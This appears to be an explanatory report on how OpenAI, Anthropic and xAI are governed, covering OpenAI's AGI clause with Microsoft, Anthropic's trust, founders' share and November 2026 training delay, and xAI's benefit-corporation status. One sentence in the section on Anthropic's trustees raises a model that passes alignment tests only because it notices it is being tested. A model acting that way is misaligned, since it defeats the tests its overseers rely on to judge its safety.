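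On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced it had confidentially filed draft paperwork with the SEC for an initial public offering. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a company's accounts and disclosures before investors see them, and does not commit the company to selling shares. OpenAI said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while," because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. At the time, investors valued it at $852 billion.

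The listing date has since moved back. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees in August that the company aimed to list by 2027. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N stock can continue alongside publicly traded shares and the Foundation would have to approve most new shares that vote on directors. But it would dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake, making it easier for other shareholders to remove directors by a two-thirds vote. The threshold for suing over the balancing duty is also much lower for listed PBCs. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive an offering.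 The committee's rights are harder for outsiders to check because they rest on a contract that OpenAI has not published.

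## The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft

For six years, a commercial contract also gave OpenAI's nonprofit some power over Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached it. Journalists came to call these terms the AGI clause. The two companies changed the terms at least twice, then dropped most of what remained in April 2026.

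### A licence that stopped at AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) explained that selling a product would have covered its computing costs but changed its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for bringing them to market. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so some of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases, Fortune (2019) noted. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told the magazine that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology.

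The dividing line was OpenAI's usual definition of AGI, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition comes from the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that is separate from the company's legal charter. The 2019 contract has almost the same wording, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a news item from the *Musk v. Altman* trial.

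OpenAI used to state on its website that its board determined when the company had attained AGI, and that AGI fell outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). The technology commentator Siegler adds that the board would make the decision in consultation with Microsoft. OpenAI's description excluded Microsoft from the AGI system but did not imply that it would lose the older models, although some later accounts describe a declaration of AGI as ending all of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

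The reasoning behind the clause comes from OpenAI's Charter, which commits it to a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. Selling ordinary software to pay for research posed little risk to that duty, but OpenAI expected AGI to bring both enormous wealth and serious danger. Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes Sam Altman saying in 2020 that a successful AGI developer might capture all the future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have." So investors' rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI, when the mission had most at stake. The clause limited what technology investors could use, in addition to the profit caps on how much money they could take out.

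Altman (2023) presented the arrangement to Congress as one of OpenAI's safeguards, stating in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that Microsoft had no board seat and that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." According to Not For Private Gain's letter, the nonprofit could have used that right, for example, to offer subsidised access to AGI or hand control of it to a government body.

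### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had signed an undisclosed agreement in 2023 with a second, financial test for AGI. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, OpenAI's systems would have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate the maximum returns due to early investors, around $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary that instead refers to systems with "the ability to generate" those profits, so OpenAI would not have needed to earn the money first.

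OpenAI apparently still decided when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could do so until October 2025. But a dollar figure would have given Microsoft a much stronger basis for challenging a declaration than a phrase about economically valuable work.

Evidence from the Musk trial helps explain where the figure came from. California Insider describes a Microsoft board memo of January 2023 that set a target return of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, about seven times the investment. From 2025 the target would rise by 20% a year, on top of adjustments for inflation, until OpenAI met it. Even without inflation, three increases would bring it to $159 billion and four to $191 billion. If the AGI test rose with the target, which the reports do not establish, OpenAI could have ended up further from meeting it over time. When The Information published its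 report, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The financial test changed the purpose of the clause. Under the Charter's definition, Microsoft would lose its claim when the technology became powerful enough. Under the 2023 version, the technology also had to be able to generate enough profit to pay investors the maximum they could receive. A system that could automate dangerous research but had a small market would not have qualified, even though it might have mattered greatly to OpenAI's mission. There is a case for the test because profits are easier to measure than general intelligence, and an investor would be unlikely to put $13 billion into a company whose board could vote the following year to end the investor's claim.

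An unnamed source in The Information's report also claimed that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that were right, the clause would have had almost no effect for the rest of the decade. The claim is hard to reconcile with events in 2025, when Microsoft pressed OpenAI to remove the clause and the companies, announcing new terms that October, described rights to models after AGI as an addition.

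### The expert panel

By mid-2025 the two companies disagreed about how close AGI was. According to OODAloop's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they would soon be able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. *Fortune* reported that Microsoft feared a premature declaration.

OpenAI and Microsoft settled the matter on October 28, 2025, the day OpenAI completed its recapitalization. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but that an "independent expert panel" would then have to verify the declaration. The companies did not name the panel's members or publish the test it would apply. The announcement also did not specify whether the Foundation's board or the board of the company it controls would make the declaration.

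As the companies described it, the panel could only respond to a declaration of AGI. It could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, which was Microsoft's worry, but it had no role if OpenAI declared it too late or never.

A verified declaration would also have changed much less than before. It would have ended

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive right of Azure, its cloud service, to host the interface (API) through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models;
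- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft, which Transformer put at roughly 20%;
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research, unless they had already run out in 2030.

Microsoft would have kept its access to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not describe. The original licence had withheld AGI from Microsoft. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that giving up the nonprofit's exclusive control over AGI was a "poignant loss" for the public.

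The research term preserved a little of the old logic. It covered OpenAI's methods for developing models, and models it meant only for research or internal use. If OpenAI had built an AGI and kept it in-house, perhaps because it seemed too dangerous to sell, Microsoft's rights to research would have ended once the panel verified the AGI, and OpenAI could apparently have withheld the system from Microsoft. Microsoft's licence would have applied if OpenAI had released it.

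Microsoft also gained the freedom to develop AGI alone or with other partners, which its earlier agreement had ruled out until 2030, according to The Decoder. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Those limits were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so they would have restricted little at first.

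### The April 2026 amendment

The October terms lasted six months. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's own chips. That day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing between them had changed (OpenAI, 2026). They said Microsoft still had its exclusive licence and that its revenue share extended to what OpenAI earned through other cloud providers. They also said the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it remained the same, but disclosed neither. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the Amazon deal but never went to court.

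Two months later, the companies amended the agreement. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress," but total payments are capped. Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC source who put the rate at 20%. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

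| Terms | What Microsoft gained | What Microsoft gave up |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Preferred partner for selling pre-AGI technology; exclusive cloud provider | $1 billion; any claim to AGI |
| 2023, as reported | No loss of rights until OpenAI's systems could earn early investors about $100 billion | Further investment, for a total of about $13 billion |
| October 2025 | Models and products through 2032, including after AGI; outside check on a declaration; freedom to build AGI itself; $250 billion of new Azure orders | First refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts; rights to its consumer hardware |
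| April 2026 | Revenue share through 2030 whatever OpenAI builds; no more payments to OpenAI | Exclusive licence; exclusive hosting of the API; revenue share without a cap |

Willison, Directions on Microsoft and The Decoder all concluded that the AGI clause was gone. They are clearly right about money and exclusivity. A declaration of AGI can no longer stop OpenAI's payments, which now depend on a date and a cap, and there is no longer any exclusivity for it to end. The October terms had already allowed Microsoft to keep its licence to models and products after AGI.

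Their conclusion may be slightly too strong where research is concerned. The April announcement covers Microsoft's rights to "models and products" but leaves out the confidential methods and in-house models, which Microsoft could use under the October terms until the panel verified AGI or until 2030. Because the companies amended their agreement rather than announcing a new one, that term may still be in force, along with the panel and the limits on computing power. If so, OpenAI could still end Microsoft's access to its unreleased research by declaring AGI within the next four years, but only if the panel agreed.

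### How good a safeguard it was

The clause's great merit was that investors could not remove it by a vote. They had no vote on the nonprofit's directors, and a majority of shares would not have let them rewrite a contract. Under the clause, Microsoft also stood to lose the product it most wanted. It evidently took that threat seriously, since it spent months trying to have the clause removed.

But the clause only let OpenAI's board withhold AGI from Microsoft. It did not slow OpenAI's own work on AGI or make the result safer. The public would benefit only if the nonprofit then used AGI better than Microsoft would have, and that depended on the nonprofit keeping control of the business.

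The board's legal right against Microsoft was stronger than its practical position. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Altman testified in 2023 that it shared the weights of its most powerful models (the numbers that make a trained model work) only with Microsoft. A board that declared AGI might have been demanding the return of a system Microsoft already had, while relying on Microsoft for the computers to run it. Microsoft had already helped defeat the board once, in November 2023, by offering to hire OpenAI's staff.

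The definition would have been hard to apply in any dispute. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. It might or might not include physical work such as roof repair, which a system that outperformed every accountant and lawyer would still be unable to do. These readings could put the arrival of AGI years apart. Altman told senators that AGI was "a weakly defined term" (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, 2025), and in August 2025 he called it "not a super useful term," according to The Decoder. OpenAI's board would have faced a long lawsuit even if it had declared AGI in good faith, and the vague wording would also have made it easy to justify a declaration meant only to win better commercial terms.

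The board had a commercial reason to declare AGI, which Siegler calls a huge conflict of interest. Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments. If OpenAI had revenue of $30 billion a year, a 20% share would be $6 billion. OpenAI's 2019 rules offered some protection. According to Not For Private Gain's letter, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. But a director with no shares may still care a good deal about the organisation's finances. OpenAI also had a reason to delay a declaration, because it needed Microsoft's capital and computing power, and the expert panel did not address that incentive.

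Secrecy made these problems worse. The 2019 contract became public only in 2026, as a trial exhibit, and the public learned of the profit test from a leak. Many of the more than 200 documents GeekWire reviewed on the companies' relationship came to light only because Musk had sued. In June 2023, Altman assured the Senate that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit. He stated the Charter's mission in his testimony but did not mention any profit test. If the companies had already agreed to one, senators could not have known that the nonprofit's right might not take effect until OpenAI could earn investors $100 billion.

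The clause's most serious weakness was that OpenAI and Microsoft could change the contract whenever they both wished. A shareholder vote could not remove the clause, but OpenAI's leaders could bargain it away, and they did. Its supporters had some warning in April 2025, when Not For Private Gain's letter cited reports that the companies were discussing Microsoft's access to AGI. They had less warning in 2026, when the companies abandoned most of the AGI terms two months after publicly confirming them. A new deal with Microsoft is not among the events that require the Foundation to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. In return for the terms it gave up, OpenAI gained the freedom to sell through Amazon and others. That is valuable to the business, and to the Foundation as a shareholder, but it does not replace a right to withhold AGI from investors.

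The nonprofit's safety committee can still halt a public release. This power falls within what Not For Private Gain (2026) calls "the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived the restructuring." Whether the committee can also withhold a model from Microsoft, which has a licence until 2032, may depend on the "appropriate safety guardrails" in the October 2025 agreement. The companies have not explained what those guardrails are.

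## Anthropic: a listed public benefit corporation with a trust and a founders' share

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. Buyers of those shares get a claim on its profits but very little say in what it does. A trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders decide the other three seats through a single share that pays no dividends. Unlike OpenAI, which began as a charity and gave investors more rights as it grew, Anthropic began as a company with investors and moved some of their usual powers to other people.

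### From the first charter to a trust

The founders left OpenAI in 2020 and incorporated Anthropic as a PBC in 2021. In its first charter, the stated public benefit was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity. By 2023 Anthropic had changed the ending to "the long-term benefit of humanity", and it kept that wording when it listed. The newer wording is slightly more useful to a board that wants to give up a profitable product to avoid a later disaster.

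Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 announcement, explains why the company thought the PBC form too weak alone. Its concern was externalities, the costs and benefits a business imposes on people who never agreed to them. Customers and suppliers can bargain with Anthropic over price and terms, but someone who falls ill because a terrorist used an AI model to make a pathogen never had a contract with the developer. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large externalities, and thought that a board answering only to stockholders would serve the public worse as those effects grew. The PBC form lets directors consider outsiders, but stockholders still decide whether the directors keep their seats, so Anthropic set out to create "a different kind of stockholder".

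An early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the documents for a 2021 funding round. The committee would not have elected a director before 2023, and Anthropic used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. In 2023 the company amended its charter to create Class T stock and gave all of it to the new trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers, drafted the arrangement and describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. The slow start gave the company time to correct an untested structure, and Anthropic also guessed that a young company works better with fewer people to consult.

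The board later grew to seven. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the trust's right to elect four of those directors to February 2026, about a year ahead of the deadline. In April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, who joined Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell as its appointees. The four were a majority of the sitting directors for only about a month, because Kreps resigned in May. The trust's appointees were then three of six directors for the rest of the summer. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), notes that the chief executive breaks ties and that Kreps's seat was still empty on October 7.

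The vacancy coincided with the largest change to Anthropic's governance since 2023. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that the company was asking shareholders to approve voting control for its founders. The board had to propose the change first, and the trust's three directors probably agreed to the founders' share, or at least could have stopped it. The casting vote does not apply when the chief executive has a conflict of interest, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, plainly had one. If he and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, stood aside, the trust's directors were a majority of the remaining four.

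### The listing and the five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26 and priced its shares at $83 on November 18. It sold 956.35 million new shares and the co-founders sold another 23.65 million, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Zinner puts the total raised at nearly $120 billion, counting a $26 billion private sale to seven technology companies and the extra shares the underwriters could buy.

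The listing kept the trust's four board seats but changed who elects the other three directors. Until then, common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, describes a single vote by Class A and Class F shareholders for all three seats. The founders can now also decide who fills the seat that Anthropic created in 2023 so that the board would hear investors' views directly.

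Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits | When it ends or converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | No end date; does not convert |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | None given on the S-1's cover |
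| F (one share) | The Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None | After 90 days with fewer than three founders in the LLC |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google; the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors; no general vote | None | No end date |

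The general vote covers what stockholders ordinarily decide, including the three board seats outside the trust's control. Class F always has 50.1% of this vote, however much other stock Anthropic issues, so the founders can outvote all Class A holders combined. The Class A shares divide the remaining 49.9%, so an investor with a tenth of all Class A stock has 4.99% of the general vote.

The trust's share does not count in the general vote, and the founders' share plays no part in electing the trust's four directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) rightly warns against adding the two shares' voting power together as if they were percentages of one vote.

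According to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%. Both hold Class N shares and have no general vote. Even if every share carried a vote alongside Class F, Amazon would have only about 7.3% of the vote (14.6% of 49.9%). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake. Either the cap uses a different measure of the stake, or the parties changed it.

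Such companies can still influence Anthropic through contracts. Anthropic depends on several of its stockholders for chips and computing capacity, and their agreements determine when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A supplier that threatened to withhold that much money would probably have more influence than a shareholder with 7% of the votes. Zinner points out that nobody has shown that a supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

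Class N also lets Anthropic set aside wealth for public purposes without giving anyone votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has put 846.8 million of these shares into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The OpenAI Foundation holds a larger fraction of its company, 26% against about 5%, and appoints the company's whole board. Anthropic's fund has no comparable power. If the fund sells its shares to outsiders, they will generally become Class A, which would divide 49.9% of the votes among more shares but leave the founders' 50.1% unchanged.

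### The founders' company

The Founder LLC began with seven members: the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. They direct the Class F share by majority vote, so while all seven remain members, any four can decide a general stockholder vote. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, and the LLC can remove a member for cause.

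If the founders cannot produce a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a board candidate and 40% oppose him, the Class F votes split the same way and the candidate wins with 60% of the total. A deadlock among the founders therefore lets Class A stockholders decide, which gives the founders a reason to settle their differences beforehand. The founders' own Class A shares, perhaps 15% of the class, would still count.

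Class F ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A alone would then decide the three open board seats, while the trust would still elect the other four. Before that, control could become quite concentrated, since two people would be a majority of a three-member LLC. Class F may also outlast the founders. According to the Reuters report, "co-founders or their successors" count towards the minimum, whereas Lichtenberg mentions only the seven founders. If successors count, the founders could preserve the share by bringing in new members.

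The founders need to keep unusually little stock to hold 50.1% of the general vote. At the time of the filing, each of the seven owned about 240 million Class A shares, for a total of roughly 1.68 billion. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, which implies some 17 billion shares in all, so the founders together held around 10%. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same share of the vote.

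Ordinary high-vote shares would not allow this. If all the stock voted, a group that owned 2% of it would need more than 49 votes a share for a majority, and would lose control if it gave away much more. Lichtenberg reports that an Anthropic founder can keep a say over Class F even after giving away 98% of their shares. If all seven founders gave away that much, they would own about 0.2% of the company. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, so the founders can sometimes keep the votes of Class A stock they donate.

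Supporters and critics of founder control can both cite these numbers. A founder who has given away most of his fortune has less to gain from releasing a dangerous model early. He also has less to lose if he is wrong, because other people bear nearly all of the loss if the share price falls. The usual defence of founder control, that the founder's own money is at stake, gets weaker with each gift. But the founders still have reason to care about the share price, since a fifth of 240 million shares was worth about $4 billion at the offer price.

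### Who the trustees are and what they can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware permits for pursuing an aim, and its aim matches the company's. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances stockholders' interests with its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named people, who can sue if the trustees do it badly, but this trust has no such beneficiaries.

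The trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to enforce it. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. If the trustees neglected the public, those entitled to sue them might have profited from the neglect. The Delaware statute that Anthropic used covers noncharitable purposes, so the state's attorney general does not supervise the trust the way California and Delaware supervise the OpenAI Foundation.

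The trust has five places and had four trustees when Anthropic listed:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help run the charity evaluator GiveWell
- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security

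Anthropic's board picked the first trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have chosen fellow trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. The 2023 rules also required them to consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. The short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does little work or one who keeps raising objections.

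Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock and have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can elect and remove the four Class T directors, offer advice and ask the company for information. Morley and colleagues describe the right to information as broad, though Anthropic can refuse to protect customers' confidences or where the cost would be clearly unreasonable. The trust also gets advance notice of certain major actions. Examples that loops found in the charter include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

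Anthropic's trustees cannot stop a model's release themselves. OpenAI's safety committee can, but Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade their elected directors to do so, or replace them with directors who would. That takes time, and it may not be entirely up to the trust. Zinner mentions that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. The trust can fill the other three on its own, but three directors are a minority on a board of seven.

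The trustees' backgrounds have also drawn criticism. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The trust's membership supports his view. The five original trustees in 2023 included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, now an OpenAI Foundation director, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation. Only Shah remains from that group, and none of the four current trustees became known for work on AI safety, the first area of expertise Anthropic lists when describing the trust's purpose.

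The present group has some strengths. The trustees' main job is choosing directors, and people who have run large institutions may be better at that than researchers are. Fontaine and Stubbs also know national security well. Still, if the company told the trust that a new model had passed its alignment tests, someone would have to know whether those tests could have caught a model that behaved well only because it had noticed it was being tested. The trustees can ask Anthropic for help, but they would then depend on the company's own account of its risks.

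### Who can overrule the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers under the 2023 design. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", needed because the trust was an experiment. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power.

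The failsafe attracted criticism early on. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned the trust's power, largely because Anthropic had disclosed neither the size of the supermajority nor the other conditions. If a few large investors could reach the threshold, the trust would survive only as long as they tolerated it. The question was still open in October 2026. In the charter then in force, loops found no way for other stockholders to override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter also referred to an unpublished voting agreement that might restrict how the trust votes.

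The founders' share changed who could use such a power. Outside investors can no longer win even a simple majority of the general vote without the founders, so a revolt by investors alone is now much less of a threat to the trust. The threat now comes from inside the company. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. Employees would presumably vote through their Class E stock, which carries a vote on only a few matters.

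Most large decisions need the support of both the founders and the trust. Selling the company, amending its charter or giving up PBC status normally requires a board proposal and then a stockholder vote. The trust's four directors can block the proposal, and the founders can defeat it in the vote.

The trust and the founders would be less evenly matched in a dispute. If the four Class T directors wanted to hold back a model and Dario Amodei refused, they could use their board majority to dismiss him as chief executive, though he would keep his board seat for as long as the founders supported him. The founders could not remove the four directors, but they could ask employees to help overrule the trust that elected those directors. OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and they would also have formal votes.

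How they would use those votes is hard to predict. Many own stock that might lose value during a long delay. But Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because of the company's reputation for responsible practices. Some of them might well side with the trust. Much would depend on whether the directors explained themselves, which OpenAI's board failed to do.

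### The trust's record

Anthropic never expected the trust to take part in ordinary commercial decisions. According to the 2023 announcement, its role is limited to extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether managers have an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks rather than rush to release them first. On that view, the trust may be working well even if it rarely acts, because directors who know that the trustees can replace them may behave well enough that the trustees never need to.

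But a trust too weak or passive to act would look much the same from outside. The public record consists mostly of appointments, which the trust has been slow to make. It left a board seat empty for at least four months while the company prepared to list, and it had not filled its own fifth seat when the prospectus came out. There is no public case of the trust removing a director, or of its directors overruling the founders on safety.

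Anthropic's stated public benefit gives outsiders little basis for judging its decisions. Morley and colleagues report that the founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. On that view, the company can serve its mission either by training a more powerful model sooner or by waiting. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. The founders' belief may be correct, but a board that holds it can defend almost any decision about how fast to develop models.

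Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that it had restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and had chosen not to build image and video generators. The restriction is better evidence that it will forgo profit, because a company short of computing power might skip video for purely commercial reasons. Anthropic also warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests even in the long term. An investor who thinks the board has neglected the mission now needs only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price, to sue over the duty to balance. The investor would, however, have to show a court what balance the directors should have struck.

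### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic was prepared to wait longer if necessary.

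Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes the essay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. Six weeks could use up a good part of Anthropic's lead over a competitor and still be a tiny fraction of the time Lifland thinks the field needs.

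Anthropic has not made clear who decided on the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that begins "We recently decided" and does not mention the board or the trust. The trustees have no authority over strategy, so they could not have ordered the delay, though they may have advised it. The directors could have ordered it, or managers could have decided and then told the board. Amodei is both chief executive and a director, so "we" fits either account.

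The delay is therefore weak evidence that the trust works. An ordinary corporation could have made the same choice, because stolen weights would cost its shareholders a great deal. The founders' control probably made the delay easier, since investors who disliked it could not vote them out. The delay does count against Mowshowitz's conclusion from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs, and outsiders have no good way to check.

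Amodei announced a second measure, which Anthropic describes as experimental. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. He presents this as a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic makes such self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. The waiting period is a voluntary policy, and Anthropic can shorten it without asking its stockholders.

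## xAI: from Nevada benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was a benefit corporation for about a year and then gave up the status without announcing it. It is now a division of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which listed its shares in June 2026. Musk holds more than four-fifths of SpaceX's votes, and he shares that control with no foundation or trust.

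### A purpose taken from the statute

Musk formed X.AI Corp. in Nevada on March 9, 2023, as an ordinary for-profit company. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), an April 14 printout from the state's business portal, lists for-profit articles and no amendment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says xAI became a benefit corporation that same month. The new purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole."

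The public heard about this eight months later. In late December, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* (2023) repeated a report by The Information and cited a Nevada filing from late November.

The purpose reported for xAI uses the same phrase that Nevada's *Chapter 78B* uses to define the "general public benefit" every benefit corporation in the state must pursue. A company can add specific benefits of its own, as Anthropic did in Delaware when it committed itself to developing AI responsibly, but xAI's reported purpose does not mention AI or safety. The words "taken as a whole" also let a company weigh harm in one place against benefits in another, so a plaintiff would have had trouble proving that xAI had failed to pursue its purpose.

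### How Nevada's law differs from Delaware's

| | Nevada benefit corporation | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit | A general benefit; specific ones are optional | At least one specific benefit |
| Directors' duty | Consider the effects on shareholders, workers, customers, the community, the environment, the company's own interests and its public purpose | Balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected and the stated benefit |
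| Report | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website | Every two years, to stockholders |
| Who can sue over the mission | The company; any director; a holder of 2% of a class or series; owners of 5% of a parent company; anyone else the articles or bylaws name | Holders of 2% of all shares or, in a listed company, of $2 million of stock if that is less |
| Vote to give up the status | Two-thirds of every class or series | A majority of the outstanding shares |

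Nevada law requires less of directors when they make a decision. They must consider the listed interests but need not give priority to any of them, unless the company has stated that a specific benefit comes first. A board could therefore consider the public's interest, choose the most profitable option and still comply.

Nevada's reporting rules are stricter than Delaware's. The board must state each year whether the company failed in any material respect to pursue its public benefit, and if so, how. The company must also assess its social and environmental performance against an outside standard. The body that wrote the standard cannot have a material financial relationship with the company, and industry representatives can fill no more than a third of that body's governing board. The statute lets a company assess itself and does not require an audit, although The Decoder reported in 2023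 that an outsider would have to assess xAI every year.

Nevada also lets more people sue. A single director who thinks the company has abandoned its purpose can sue without owning any shares. For shareholders, the 2% test applies to a single class or series. If a series of preferred stock makes up 5% of all shares, someone who holds 2% of that series can sue while owning 0.1% of the company. One ground for suing is a failure to deliver or post the annual report.

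Neither the company nor its directors owe damages for failing to create a public benefit, but a court can make the company pay a winning plaintiff's expenses if it broke the rules without justification. As in Delaware, people cannot sue just because they were supposed to benefit.

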